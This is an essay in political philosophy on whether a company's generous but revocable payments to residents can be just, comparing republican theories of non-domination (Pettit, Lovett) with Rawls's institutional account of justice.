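# Whether a fair distribution granted at a dominator's discretion can be just

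## The question, an example and the basic ideas

Distributive justice is the part of political philosophy that deals with how income, wealth and other benefits, and the burdens that go with them, should be divided among the members of a society. People usually have a right to their shares, for example under a wage contract, a title deed or a pension law. But a powerful party may also give everyone a fair share while remaining free to stop, and philosophers disagree about whether such an arrangement can be just.

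Suppose a company owns the machines that produce nearly all of a country's income. It pays every resident $60,000 a year and has never missed a payment, but no law or contract obliges it to pay, and it may stop at will. Under the alternative, a law gives each resident a claim to $45,000 a year, enforceable in court. Both arrangements divide the money equally, so the choice between them is not about equality. Residents who prefer the law give up $15,000 a year, a quarter of what the company pays, for a claim that does not depend on the company's goodwill. The example is invented, though some AI companies and their owners have made offers that resemble parts of it.

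### Fair shares, just arrangements, free people

Three questions about the example are easy to confuse: whether the residents' shares are fair, whether the arrangement that produces those shares is just, and whether the residents are free.

We judge the shares by comparing what people hold. Strict egalitarians, who want everyone to have the same level of material goods, can accept either arrangement, and anyone who also wants people to have more will prefer the company's. A table of residents' incomes would be enough to make this judgment, but it would not show who could cut those incomes to zero next year.

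Judging the arrangement involves more than judging the distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* defines its subject as a society's laws, institutions and policies, the distributions that result from them, or both, which leaves open whether a good distribution is enough. The same encyclopedia's *Justice* says the most plausible candidate for a core meaning of justice in general is the definition in Justinian's sixth-century code of Roman law: "the constant and perpetual will to render to each his due". The company has been constant so far, but whether it has given the residents their due depends on whether they were due anything. If they had a moral claim to income from the machines, the company has been paying a debt that no court would enforce; otherwise, its payments have been gifts.

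Payments that nobody can enforce can still be a matter of justice. Enforceable claims and justice normally go together, since people can demand justice but can only ask for charity. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a counterexample: parents who give presents to their children ought to treat each child fairly, although neither the children nor anyone else may rightfully force them to. The residents' lack of recourse is therefore a reason to suspect that the company's arrangement falls short of justice, but showing that it does takes further argument.

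### Power over choices

The question about freedom comes mainly from republican theory, a tradition unconnected to any political party that Philip Pettit, Quentin Skinner and Frank Lovett have revived in recent decades. Republicans in this sense hold that a person is free when nobody has unchecked power over her choices. The most basic term in their argument is interference. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one agent interferes in another's choice by removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option, or by credibly threatening to do so.

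Suppose a resident is deciding whether to criticise the company in public. The company removes the option if it shuts the only places where she could speak. It misrepresents the option if it falsely tells her that criticism is a crime. It replaces the option if it attaches a penalty, because "criticise the company and lose $60,000" is a different option from "criticise the company".

One might object that a company that stops giving takes nothing away. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, notes that a reward a person may refuse only adds an option to the ones she had, while a penalty changes an option she already had. It is less clear which of these describes a payment that stops when a resident criticizes the company. Niko Kolodny argues, in a passage Pettit quotes, that interference is either invading someone's body or property or leaving her with worse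 choices than she is entitled to. On that reading, whether the company interferes depends on whether the residents were entitled to the money, which is itself part of the question. Pettit's own definition does not mention entitlement. He counts a cost that matters to the person as interference, so a company that cut off its critics would be interfering in their speech, whoever had the better claim to the income.

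Domination is being subject to another agent's power to interfere in one's choices at will, whether or not the agent uses that power. Non-domination is being secure against such power. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out at election time but lets the worker speak. The worker can speak, but only by the employer's permission. Isaiah Berlin, who defended the rival view that freedom is the absence of interference, compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who has left every door open but can shut any of them at will.

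The phrase "at will" is central here. Republicans often call such power arbitrary, meaning that it is unchecked by rules or by the people subject to it. The word is descriptive and does not imply that the holder uses the power badly, or even unpredictably. The company in the example has arbitrary power even though it has behaved predictably.

Arbitrary power is also not quite the same as discretion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, the US Congress gives the Federal Reserve, the central bank, considerable discretion, but the bank must answer for how it pursues publicly known goals. Republican theorists disagree about what kind of check is enough. Lovett requires effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about. Pettit requires control by the people subject to the power. For example, a woman gives a friend the key to her drinks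 cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. If he refuses her a drink tonight, he is following her instructions.

The company fails both tests, and it would still fail both if it published a rule for its payments that it could rewrite at any time. If an independent court held the company to the rule, and residents had no say in what the rule was, the company would do better on Lovett's test but not on Pettit's.

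The same distinctions apply to benefits. A discretionary benefit is one that the giver can reduce or end at will, without the recipient having any recourse. A secured benefit is one that the recipient can claim as a right and enforce against whoever must provide it. The recourse must exist in practice, and a statute does not always supply it. Cotton, in *Lovett's Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice*, quotes Pettit's list of people who live at the mercy of another, which includes a parent on welfare whose children get meal vouchers or go without at the caprice of a counter clerk. Even if the programme is public and its budget has been voted, the vouchers are discretionary for that parent.

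The $45,000 also has a weakness, because the legislature that passed the law could repeal it. Republican theorists recognize this problem, since law that changes daily is no better than no law, and a state strong enough to protect people from a company is also strong enough to dominate them. The residents' claim to the money is therefore only as secure as their control over the people who could abolish it.

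### The kindly master

The best-known republican argument starts from a well-meaning slaveholder. The law lets him treat the people he enslaves more or less as he pleases, but he leaves them alone. If freedom is the absence of interference, they already have a good deal of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws out two further consequences of this view that many people find hard to accept. The people he enslaves must be freer, as well as better off, than those enslaved by a cruel man. And an enslaved person who stays on the master's good side by reading his moods must become freer as that skill improves.

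Republicans conclude that freedom depends on how power is arranged, not on what the powerful happen to do. If a master becomes a better person, life under him improves, but no one becomes free. For people to become free, he has to dominate them less, either because he loses power or because they need him less.

Slavery is wrong in many ways at once, and Pettit quotes with approval Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of such cases is "heavily overdetermined". Pettit sees in them a complaint about power, while Kolodny sees a complaint about ranking beneath another person. The example alone cannot show which of them is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) also surveys an ongoing dispute about whether power that nobody uses is domination at all.

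The company is also milder than the slaveholder. It does not own anyone, and its power over people comes from their dependence on it for income. Pettit offers closer modern parallels in the husband whose wife lacks powers that law or custom gives him, and the employer who may fire at will. But an employee can sometimes leave. On Lovett's account, as Cotton summarises it, a boss does not dominate a worker with independent wealth, because she could easily do without the job. The residents have no such option, since nearly all income comes from the company. In this respect their position is worse than that of most employees, however large the payment.

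A reader who accepts everything republicans say about the master has accepted only a claim about freedom. To conclude that the arrangement is unjust, the reader must also accept the premise that justice requires this kind of freedom. Pettit and Lovett accept it because they understand justice itself in terms of freedom from domination. (Pettit uses "social justice" for relations among citizens and "political justice", or legitimacy, for the state's power, so if a government owned the machines, he would call the complaint one of political justice.) Someone who rejects the premise can consistently say that the residents are unfree and that their shares are just.

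### Secure but unequal

In the converse case, everyone is secure but the shares are unfair. Suppose every resident has an enforceable legal right to $25,000 a year, and half of them also own inherited property that brings in another $40,000. The average is still $45,000. Suppose too that $25,000 is enough for anyone to live without taking orders or currying favour, and that the courts protect everyone equally. Nobody dominates anybody, but half the residents have $65,000 a year and half have $25,000, and the only reason for the difference is inheritance.

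Southwood (2015), in *Republican Justice*, raises a similar case as an objection to Pettit. His rich and poor citizens also differ only in their grandparents' fortunes, and taxes on the rich have already brought the poor just above the level of resources that Pettit's theory requires. The society still seems unfair to Southwood, and to that extent unjust, and he thinks Pettit cannot explain why.

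Pettit acknowledges that such inequality can remain. In his 2024 chapter, he writes that equally free people may all have the liberty to travel where they like while only some can afford a private plane. Southwood reports Pettit's two replies to the charge of injustice. One is that very large gaps in wealth would in practice undermine the security of the poor, so a society free of domination could not contain them. The other is that theories that demand more fairness than this often read like "moral fantasies" about how God should have arranged the world.

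Southwood answers that a gap need not be enormous to be undeserved, and that a somewhat higher inheritance tax is realistic. His argument is the stronger one. The reply about practical effects limits how unequal a secure society can be, but it gives no reason to call the remaining inequality fair, and governments routinely tax inheritances.

Republicans condemn the company's arrangement, however generous, because the residents live under a power they cannot check, but they can accept the unequal society if everyone in it is secure enough. John Rawls judged a society's main institutions together, which he called the basic structure. On his view, the company's record of payment matters less than whether public rules guarantee people's liberties and shares, and inherited advantages are acceptable only if, among other conditions, they benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. Luck egalitarians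 hold that nobody should be worse off than others through no fault of their own, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* puts it. They find no unjust inequality in equal payments of $60,000, treat the insecurity as a separate or contributing wrong, and object strongly to the inherited gap. Relational egalitarians ask whether people stand as equals to one another, so they object to the company if it turns residents into supplicants, and to inherited wealth where it sets some people above others. In Kolodny's version of this view, the evil is subordination, which means standing beneath another natural person in a social hierarchy. A company is not a natural person, so the residents' complaint would have to be about the people who own or run it.

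## The view that justice is equal freedom from domination

Pettit and Lovett both define justice in terms of domination, so they agree that generosity alone cannot make the company's arrangement just. But Pettit requires a just society to give every citizen enough security to deal with the others as an equal, whereas Lovett requires its institutions to keep total domination as low as possible.

### Enough security for everyone

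People cannot be secure in every choice they might want to make, because one person's choices can interfere with another's. Pettit therefore begins with a limited set of choices that he calls the basic liberties, which are those that matter for flourishing in a particular society. His examples from our own society include managing one's affairs, associating with others, moving house, getting access to material resources and entering contracts.

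Southwood, who sets out the version of the theory in Pettit's 2012 book *On the People's Terms*, reports two conditions that a choice must meet to belong in the set. Each citizen must be able to exercise it while all the others do too, and exercising it must be compatible with exercising the rest of the set. Changing one's occupation meets these conditions, but using any land as one wishes does not, since two people with different plans for the same field cannot both carry them out. A legislature can sometimes change a choice so that it meets the conditions, for instance by giving each person control of the land she owns. Pettit expects constitutions and statutes to settle only the outline of the set, with judges filling in the detail case by case.

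To be secure in these liberties, a person needs laws that permit the choice, protect her when she makes it and give her recourse against anyone who interferes. Pettit adds resources if she lacks the means to make the choice at all. He notes that people may lack the means although nobody has wronged them, because they were born with a limited capacity to earn or because a new technology has made their hard-earned skills redundant. Welfare laws should enable them to exercise their liberties and should stop others from exploiting their plight, for example by offering them contracts that would put them under another's power.

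Pettit uses what he calls the eyeball test to decide whether security is adequate. People pass it if they can look one another in the eye without anyone's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. In the wording Southwood quotes, nobody should have "to bow or scrape, toady or kowtow, fawn or flatter". Bookforum, discussing Pettit's later book *Just Freedom*, quotes a version that makes allowance for excessive timidity and applies the most demanding local standards. The standard therefore differs between societies and presumably rises as a society gets richer.

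The test depends on whether people have reason to fear or defer to others, not on how they feel. A timid person who trembles before someone with no power over her is still free, while a brave person who defies a master who could ruin him is not. People can also pass the test without complete legal protection. The threat of a trivial penalty gives them little reason to grovel, and Pettit thinks that social norms or the prospect of ostracism may be enough, and be seen to be enough, to keep a richer citizen from using some kinds of power.

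Pettit insists on equality of status, and quotes Cicero's remark that if liberty "isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all". But he does not ask for equal amounts of protection or money. Southwood describes the theory as egalitarian about status and sufficientarian about choice, meaning that everyone must reach a threshold of undominated choice, above which some may have more than others.

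So far the theory concerns what Pettit calls social justice, which covers citizens' relations with one another and with firms. Political justice, or legitimacy, raises a further problem because the state cannot follow each citizen's will when citizens disagree about what it should do. Pettit answers that citizens have to constrain the state together, on terms that protect each of them.

Southwood notes that Pettit takes the two kinds of justice to be independent. A benign despot might give people justice in their dealings with one another and still be illegitimate, and a legitimate government might be too incompetent to deliver social justice. The company example casts doubt on the first possibility. A despot who orders the courts to enforce the payments improves the residents' position against the company, but their claim lasts only as long as he allows it, so they now depend on his permission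 instead of the company's.

### As little domination as possible

In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Lovett defines people as dominated to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. Cotton explains each part of this definition. Two parties are in a social relationship if the best choice for one depends on how the other behaves or is likely to respond. A worker deciding whether to ask for overtime has to guess how the boss will react, so the two are in a social relationship. A customer and a seller at a busy station newsstand are not, because the customer pays the same for a newspaper whether he is charming or rude, and the seller cannot get a higher price by bargaining. Dependence is a matter of how hard it would be to leave the relationship, and power is arbitrary if it is not constrained by effective, publicly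 known rules.

All of this comes in degrees, so Lovett can add domination up. He holds that a society is just to the extent that its basic structure minimises the "expected sum total domination" of its present and future members, as quoted by BIEN, an international network for the discussion of basic income. Everybody's domination counts equally. The total is "expected" because nobody can know exactly what a set of institutions will lead to, so each possible total is weighted by its probability. A reform with an even chance of leaving a total of 40 or 100 has an expected total of 70, so it is better than one certain to leave 80. Lovett also limits the demand to avoidable domination, so a society is not unjust because of domination it could not prevent.

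Lovett's case for a basic income starts from needs such as food and shelter, which nobody regards as optional. A person who cannot meet these needs himself depends on whoever can. If he is poor enough, he will take a job under a boss who can demand almost anything, because he would lose his livelihood if he quit. Charity does not solve the problem. In a passage that Cotton quotes, Lovett writes that depending on someone who can arbitrarily withhold what one needs amounts to domination, and that whether the donor does supply it is "neither here nor there".

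With an income that arrives regardless of what the recipient does, the worker could afford to leave and the poor person would not have to please a donor. Lovett (2009), in *Domination and Distributive Justice*, accordingly argues that minimising domination commits us to some form of unconditional basic income. A conditional benefit would tend to help less, because somebody would have to judge whether the recipient had met the conditions, and that person might be like Pettit's capricious counter clerk.

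The right size for the grant is less clear. BIEN reports that Lovett calls it "a more difficult problem than one might expect" in the book. One difficulty is that a small grant will not let people leave bad jobs, while a large one requires a tax authority with considerable reach. Past some point, an extra $1,000 will also make little difference to anyone's ability to leave.

Pettit takes a similar position on work. In *Non-Domination, Workplace Republicanism, and the Justification of Worker Voice and Control*, Breen (2017) says that Pettit and Lovett both think existing regulation, a free market and a right of exit backed by a basic income are enough to counter domination by employers. The "workplace republicans" Breen discusses disagree and put more weight on giving workers a voice in how firms are run.

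### Ten people or a hundred

Pettit's floor and Lovett's sum can lead to different policies. Suppose a town of a hundred residents has to choose between two ways of administering the $45,000 payment, and no better one is feasible. Under an automatic scheme, ninety residents get their money without dealing with anybody, but the other ten have irregular papers and depend on an official who may refuse them for any reason. Under a shared scheme, all hundred deal with an official who may delay a payment by a few days but can do nothing worse. Suppose also that, on an invented scale from 0 to 10, the ten residents suffer domination at level 8 under the automatic scheme, and everyone suffers it at level 1 under the shared scheme. Total domination is then 80 under the automatic scheme and 100 under the shared scheme.

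On Lovett's principle, the automatic scheme is more just because it involves less total domination, 80 rather than 100. Pettit would choose the shared scheme if level 1 is mild enough to pass the eyeball test, and a possible delay of a few days probably is. Under the automatic scheme, ten residents have to flatter an official, and the convenience of the other ninety does not help them. If even level 1 were too much, the shared scheme would make everyone equally unfree. Southwood points out that this would satisfy a demand for equal status alone, so Pettit also needs the floor.

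Many people will side with Pettit, since counting everyone equally in a sum does not protect anyone in particular. But Lovett's principle has an advantage in societies where many people are below the floor and the government cannot lift them all at once. It gives a reason to reduce someone's domination from level 8 to level 5, even though she would still fail the eyeball test. Nobody can measure domination this finely, which is a bigger problem for Lovett than for Pettit because Lovett has to add it up.

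### The company under both theories

The two theories lead to the same verdict in the company example. On Pettit's theory, access to material resources is one of the basic liberties, and most of the others cost money to exercise. The company can cut off a resident's income without answering to anyone, so a resident who would like to criticise it has a good reason to keep quiet. She can look the other residents in the eye, because they are all in the same position, but not the people who run the company. Kolodny's rival ideal is about ranking beneath such people, while for Pettit a company can itself dominate. Social pressure is unlikely to make up for the missing law, since the company can harm the residents much more than their disapproval can harm it.

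Pettit says that the eyeball test does not count deference meant to win someone's affection or patronage. This exception makes sense for an artist who courts one rich collector among several and loses only some extra income if she fails. It does not excuse the company when a resident flatters it to keep receiving payments she needs for food and rent, even if we call those payments gifts. If the company stops paying, she loses the means of exercising the liberties that the test is supposed to protect.

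For Lovett, the residents are in much the same position as people who live on charity. They need the money, they have almost nowhere else to get it, and no rule constrains the giver, so the company's perfect record of payment does not make the arrangement just.

The size of the payment still matters somewhat. A resident who lives on $45,000 a year and saves the other $15,000 will have $150,000 after ten years, ignoring interest, which would support her for three years and four months if the company stopped paying. Lovett should count this as progress, since he treats dependence as a matter of degree and she is now less dependent. But she is safer only because the savings are legally hers. She also needs someone to sell her food and housing, and in a country where one company owns nearly all the productive machines, the seller may be that company.

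A law could solve the problem directly, but it would have to give each resident a right to the payment, let her sue without the company's consent, and remove the company's power to change the amount. That would largely satisfy Lovett, while Pettit would also want the residents to share control of the legislature. Other options are to break up the company, so that residents could get an income from someone else, or to give them a say in running it. The workplace republicans' emphasis on voice looks more promising here than a right of exit, because residents have hardly anywhere else to go.

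These changes need not affect the amount. If the law required the company to pay $60,000, the residents would receive as much as before, and both theorists could accept the arrangement as just. Pettit compares protective laws to antibodies, which make a person immune to a disease just by being in her blood. A resident with an enforceable claim is likewise independent of the company's will, even if she never has to go to court. Critics who doubt that a power matters when its holder will almost certainly never use it will find the comparison less convincing.

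If $60,000 by right is not available, Pettit should prefer $45,000 by right to $60,000 at the company's discretion, so long as $45,000 is enough to live on without deferring to anyone. He can do so without accusing the company of wrongdoing. On his account, the complaint may be against the state, which could have protected people and failed to, and he warns against turning every complaint into an indictment.

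### How much is enough

The payment that would satisfy Pettit could be much smaller than $45,000. Suppose again that $25,000 a year is enough for anyone to live without taking orders or currying favour, and that the country has a million residents. Setting the payment by law at $25,000 instead of $45,000 would leave the company's owners with an extra $20 billion a year. Every resident would still have an enforceable claim and enough money to pass the eyeball test, so Pettit would have no evident ground for calling the smaller payment socially unjust.

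The example supports a general objection, which Bookforum puts in terms of goods. Pettit calls freedom a gateway good because it gives people access to other goods, but theorists of justice usually want to know how goods should be distributed. A society that guarantees everyone freedom must still decide how much of those other goods each person gets. Southwood's inheritance case illustrated the same point.

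Kyle Swan has argued that republican theory supports only modest redistribution, and the $20 billion shows why one might think so. Transfers up to the floor reduce domination because they let people refuse bad bargains. Beyond the floor, another dollar makes a resident richer without making her noticeably freer from anyone's power. If good labour law and accessible courts can provide some of the protection, the floor may be lower still. But this redistribution is modest only compared with what theories of fair shares require. An unconditional $25,000 for every resident would be very large by the standards of existing welfare states.

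Pettit has a better answer to the owners' $20 billion than he had to Southwood's inheritance case, because this gap is large enough to threaten the residents' security. Owners with an extra $20 billion a year could buy newspapers, finance parties and hire most of the country's good lawyers, and the residents might soon lose control over the payment law. Pettit would then have a reason of political justice to limit the owners' wealth. But if strict rules on campaign money and media ownership protected the residents just as well, he would no longer have that reason, and the owners could keep the money. Someone who finds the division unfair will want to object to the division itself, while this argument concerns only what the $20 billion might do to other people's freedom.

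Republicans could also argue for a higher minimum payment. If the eyeball test uses the most demanding local standards, $25,000 may be too little in a country where $60,000 is normal, because a person far below the norm might have to defer to others to get housing, credit or a hearing. This is plausible when the gap is wide, but it justifies raising the payment only until the person no longer has reason to defer.

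Southwood also doubts that any minimum level of protection can deliver the equal status that Pettit wants. If full-time and casual workers both have enough legal protection to count as free, but full-time workers have more, Southwood thinks the casual workers have a more dominated status. Pettit might reply that status does not come in degrees, so everyone above the threshold has it equally. Southwood compares this to saying that two people are equally affluent because both are above some threshold for affluence, even though one has far more money.

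The comparison is not decisive, because affluence depends only on how much one has, whereas the eyeball test asks whether one person has reason to defer to another. Two workers with unequal protection can both lack any such reason, and in that respect they are equals. But this requires that the better protected gain no power over the others. Southwood's example of wealthy white men in positions of economic power, who have considerably more resources and protection than everyone else, suggests that they often would.

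### Lovett's principle and Cotton's critique

Lovett uses his principle to support a basic income, which makes it look more generous, but Cotton argues that the principle does not require one. If the worry is that poor people will accept jobs in which bosses dominate them, the state could ban such jobs, as every state bans slavery. Or it could promote competition between employers until workers could leave any one of them without loss. Each policy would reduce domination, but the resulting distributions of money would differ, so Cotton concludes that we need some other value to choose between them.

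Lovett anticipated the proposal to ban dominating contracts, and worried that a state which policed labour contracts so closely would itself become a great source of domination. Cotton replies that, on Lovett's own definition, officials who follow public rules and goals do not have arbitrary power, however much they interfere. Cotton adds that collecting the taxes for a basic income may be even more intrusive than policing contracts, since people have an incentive to hide their income from the tax office, while workers who suffer domination often have reason to report it.

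The reply about definitions is fair, but it assumes that officials follow the rules. A labour inspectorate that examined every contract would have many opportunities to depart from the rules, and Lovett is concerned with the domination one should expect from real institutions. A uniform payment to everyone leaves officials less to decide, so his preference for a basic income is reasonable, though it rests on a prediction about how governments behave.

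Cotton also points to rules that end domination but treat people badly. Suppose a firmly established norm requires well-off people to give beggars whatever coins they have on them, and nothing more, whether the beggars are charming or furious. The beggars then have no reason to ingratiate themselves with passers-by. Cotton thinks they are free from domination, and asks whether giving them pennies can really be as just as giving them meals, housing and medical treatment. Similarly, a contract that rules out all parental leave gives the boss no discretion over it, but that does not make the contract fair.

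A republican can answer the case of the coins. A hungry person with a few pennies must accept almost any terms from the next person who offers him a room or a job, so the norm protects him only from passers-by. Pettit would add that the hungry person lacks the resources to exercise his basic liberties. The parental leave case is harder. If the workers have savings and other offers, and the contract binds both sides, nobody has arbitrary power over them, and their remaining complaint is about how the contract divides benefits and burdens.

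Cotton also finds a gap in Lovett's definition that matters for an economy run by machines. A factory pollutes a poor farmer's land, and nothing he could say, do or pay would make any difference to its owner. Since the owner's best course does not depend on the farmer, the two are not in a social relationship as Lovett defines it, and so the owner does not dominate him. If the company in our example needed no workers, feared no protest and ignored the residents when it set their payments, then on Cotton's reading it would not dominate them either, although it could leave them destitute next month. It would dominate them if it rewarded flattery.

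That cannot be right, and Lovett's own remarks about charity suggest he would not accept it, since he treats the power to withhold what people need as enough for domination. If Cotton has read the definition correctly, it needs amending so that an indifferent party can still count as dominating. Pettit avoids the problem because he requires the dominating party to know about its power to interfere, but does not require its decisions to respond to what the other party does.

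Republicans can also deny that they offered a complete account of fairness. Southwood suggests such a reply on Pettit's behalf. Some theories of justice only evaluate societies, while others, including Pettit's, are meant to guide governments. He could therefore concede that a society with undeserved gaps in wealth is to that extent unjust, but still hold that a government does better to follow one workable principle than several that may conflict. But once Pettit grants that the $25,000 law may be unjust, he needs a reason why the legislature should ignore the injustice when it could remedy it by changing the figure in the law.

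Lovett has more room to make such a concession. Lovett and Whitfield (2013), in *Republicanism and Perfectionism*, describe republicanism as any political doctrine that gives a central place to minimising domination. They say Pettit's 1997 book treats that principle as absolute, so that other principles count only where they do not conflict with it. Lovett's 2010 book, they say, treats it as one principle among several, with some priority when principles conflict. On the second view, a republican may add a principle of fair shares and apply it to the $20 billion. McBride (2015), in *Freedom as non-domination*, accepts non-domination as a distinctive and attractive ideal and also explores how it might fit into a larger theory of egalitarian justice.

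A combined theory of this kind would meet most of Cotton's objections, but its supporters would have to give up the claim that justice is only freedom from domination. They could object to the company's $60,000 because the company can withdraw it, and to the $25,000 law because the owners keep too much. If those were the only two arrangements on offer, they would have to decide how much unfairness to accept in exchange for a secure claim, which "a certain priority" does not specify.

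## Rawls: justice as a property of institutions

The American philosopher John Rawls developed the best-known theory that combines secure liberties with fair shares. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) asks which principles people would choose for their society's basic structure if none of them knew their own class, talents or idea of a good life. He thinks whatever they agreed on behind this "veil of ignorance" would be fair, because nobody could shape the principles to suit himself. The company's arrangement is unjust under the principles he arrives at. Pettit thinks Rawls reaches such verdicts too indirectly, and that Rawls's theory leaves room for domination by people who happen to behave well.

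### The two principles

Under the first principle, each person has an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that everyone can have together. The main ones Rawls lists are voting and holding office, speech and assembly, conscience and thought, freedom from assault and psychological oppression, personal property, and protection against arbitrary arrest and seizure. He leaves out the right to own means of production and unlimited freedom of contract, both of which companies often claim. A government that taxed the company heavily, or bought out its machines, would therefore not infringe anyone's basic liberties.

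Under the second principle, inequalities of wealth and authority are just only if they meet two conditions. They must work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off group, a requirement called the difference principle. They must also be attached to positions open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity, which means that people with similar talents and motivation have similar chances, whatever class they were born into. The first principle takes priority, so a society may not give up basic liberties in return for higher incomes.

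Rawls compares people's positions using primary goods, which any rational person presumably wants whatever else she wants. *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001) lists five kinds: basic rights and liberties, freedom of movement and choice of occupation, the powers that go with offices and positions of authority, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. The social bases of self-respect are the features of a society's institutions that people need to have a firm sense of their own worth.

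In the company example, unlike a table of incomes, a table of primary goods would show that a few directors can decide whether anyone else gets paid. For Rawls, society distributes that authority too, and an unequal distribution of it needs a justification that the people with the least could accept.

### Why the right amounts are not enough

Rawls separates the subject of his principles from what he calls allocative justice, the division of a stock of goods among particular people whose needs and desires we know. *Allocative justice* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015) mentions a wealthy person deciding which charities to support. Rawls did not design his principles for such decisions. If someone asks in the abstract whether one division of a given stock among known people is better than another, he thinks "there is simply no answer to this question". This counts against reading Rawls as a judge of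 outcomes, as some readers do, who would approve of what a company paid as long as the worst-off group could not receive more.

Rawls's principles apply to the rules under which people produce things and acquire claims to them. He compares a just economy to a series of fair bets. If the odds are fair, people bet voluntarily and nobody cheats, the final distribution of cash is fair whatever it turns out to be, because we have no separate standard for who should end up with how much. He calls this pure procedural justice. A criminal trial is different because we know what the result should be (the court convicts the guilty and nobody else) but have no procedure that always produces it. In the betting case, a distribution is fair only if fair bets actually produced it. Showing that they could have produced it isn't enough, because fair bets could produce almost any distribution.

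Similarly, matching the result of just institutions does not make the company's payments just. Such institutions might well have given every resident the same $60,000, but none exist in the example.

The residents also lack what Rawls calls legitimate expectations. In a just scheme, people who do what the public rules encourage acquire a right to what the rules provide, and everyone else must honour it. A resident who takes out a mortgage relying on the company's record has made a reasonable prediction but has not acquired such a right.

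Residents who do no work in a machine economy still cooperate with the company. They obey the property laws that make the machines the company's, and without their obedience it would have no secure title to anything. Rawls reserves the term "allocation" for dividing goods among people who did not produce them and who stand in no cooperative relations. The residents seem to meet the first condition, but they do not meet the second. Rawls also remarks, when he discusses socialism, that productive assets would be just as productive if they had fallen out of the sky, and that it does not follow that private owners should receive the income from them.

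Rawls cares about outcomes. He chooses between sets of institutions largely by what people in the worst-off position can expect from them over their lives, and he wants taxes and transfers to raise that as far as they can. But he does not think we can tell whether a payment is just from its size alone.

### Owners, voters and kind rulers

In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls says he should have distinguished more sharply between a welfare state and a property-owning democracy, a term he took from the economist James Meade. Many early readers had thought a generous welfare state would satisfy him. A welfare state may leave most productive wealth in a few hands, and it redistributes income at the end of each period to people who need help. A property-owning democracy spreads the ownership of capital and skills at the beginning, through inheritance law and education.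 Rawls says the aim is to "put all citizens in a position to manage their own affairs", as well as to help those who have bad luck.

In the *Restatement*, Rawls rejects welfare-state capitalism. He accepts only property-owning democracy and liberal socialism. Under liberal socialism, the public owns the means of production, but firms still compete in markets. He worries, among other things, that the welfare state may create a discouraged underclass that lives on benefits and takes no part in politics.

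So Rawls would not be satisfied with either arrangement in the company example. The $45,000 law is a great improvement because it gives residents a secure claim, but it leaves one company owning nearly everything that produces income. The residents would have a very generous welfare state. A Rawlsian would want them to own the machines, either through individual shareholdings or through the state. If neither form of ownership were possible yet, the law would still be the better of the two arrangements, since Rawls accepts that in practice we usually have to pick the least unjust option available.

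Rawls objects to concentrated ownership mainly for political reasons. He distinguishes a liberty from its worth to the person who has it. On his account, poverty does not take away someone's freedom of speech, but it makes that freedom worth less to her. (Pettit counts the resources needed to exercise a liberty as part of the liberty itself.) Rawls accepts unequal worth for most liberties so long as the difference principle holds, but he requires the political liberties to have what he calls fair value. This means that similarly able and motivated citizens have roughly the same chance of winning office and influencing decisions, whatever their wealth. He thinks giving everyone a vote is not enough, because where parties and elections are privately funded, the funders decide which proposals get a hearing. His remedies include public funding for parties and a wide distribution of property.

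The first of these remedies would do little for the residents. If a candidate proposed to tax the company, every voter would know that it could stop all payments the day after the election, even if it had never spent a dollar on politics. The company would not have to make a threat, and no amount of public money for the candidate's campaign would change what voters stood to lose. Only the second remedy, dispersing ownership, addresses the company's power to stop the payments.

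Rawls comes closest to discussing a generous dominator in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), his book on international justice. He describes a benevolent absolutism, which honours human rights but gives its members no meaningful role in political decisions, and he denies that such a society is well ordered. He counts some societies without democratic elections as well ordered, provided that they respect human rights and genuinely consult their members, but a benevolent absolutism fails even this low standard, however well it treats people.

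The company is not a government, and Rawls's point about absolutism concerns people's voice in decisions, not the security of their incomes. But a body that decides each year whether a whole population gets an income is making the kind of decision he thinks people should have a say in. He is also stricter about the benign despot than Pettit is on Southwood's reading. For Rawls, the vote is one of the basic liberties, so a society under a despot cannot satisfy even his first principle.

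In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls reports a tenet of classical liberalism that if people had to choose between the political liberties and all the others, they should prefer a good sovereign who respected conscience and the rule of law. He says that his own theory allows this ranking of the liberties but does not require it. The ranking does not help the company, because it would let people accept less political liberty in exchange for greater security in their other liberties, and the company is offering them money.

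### The goodwill objection

Rawls chooses his principles on the assumption that people will generally comply with them. He calls this part of his work ideal theory, and leaves the question of how to respond to injustice for later. Pettit thinks the assumption hides a serious problem. If everybody complies, the strong comply too, so a society that satisfies the principles "may be well ordered just because the powerful generally display goodwill towards others", as he writes in *On the People's Terms* (quoted in Moen's *Eliminating Terms of Confusion*). He concludes that Rawls does not regard domination as a problem in itself.

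The objection is weak for the basic liberties. On Rawls's definition, a person has such a liberty only if she is legally free to act and other people have a legal duty not to obstruct her. Someone who can practise her religion only because a powerful neighbour has decided to leave her alone does not have liberty of conscience in this sense. Rawls's argument for that liberty is also close to a republican one. He says the people behind the veil could not allow the dominant religion to persecute the others "if it wishes", even if each of them would probably belong to it. They have nothing to gain by leaving the matter to chance, so they might as well guarantee their freedom from the start.

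Rawls also thinks that even a well-ordered society needs courts and penalties to secure compliance, although it may never have to use the penalties. His reason is that citizens who trust one another fairly well may still suspect that others are cheating on their taxes, and the suspicion alone can cause a fair scheme to break down. Penalties remove the suspicion. If people trusted one another completely, this reason would disappear, but Pettit would still want the penalties because without them the strong could do as they liked.

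Pettit's argument is stronger for income, which is not a basic liberty. The difference principle ranks institutions by how much the worst-off group can expect, and as Rawls states it, the principle does not require that their share be guaranteed. It does take risk into account. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that the company will permanently stop paying. Over thirty years, a resident can then expect an average total of about $1.34 million from the company, compared with $1.35 million under the $45,000 law (if the law lasts). If the chance is only 1%, the expected total from the company rises to about $1.55 million, which makes it the better option. So the difference principle, applied to income alone, gives residents a reason to worry about an unreliable company but no reason to object to a reliable one.

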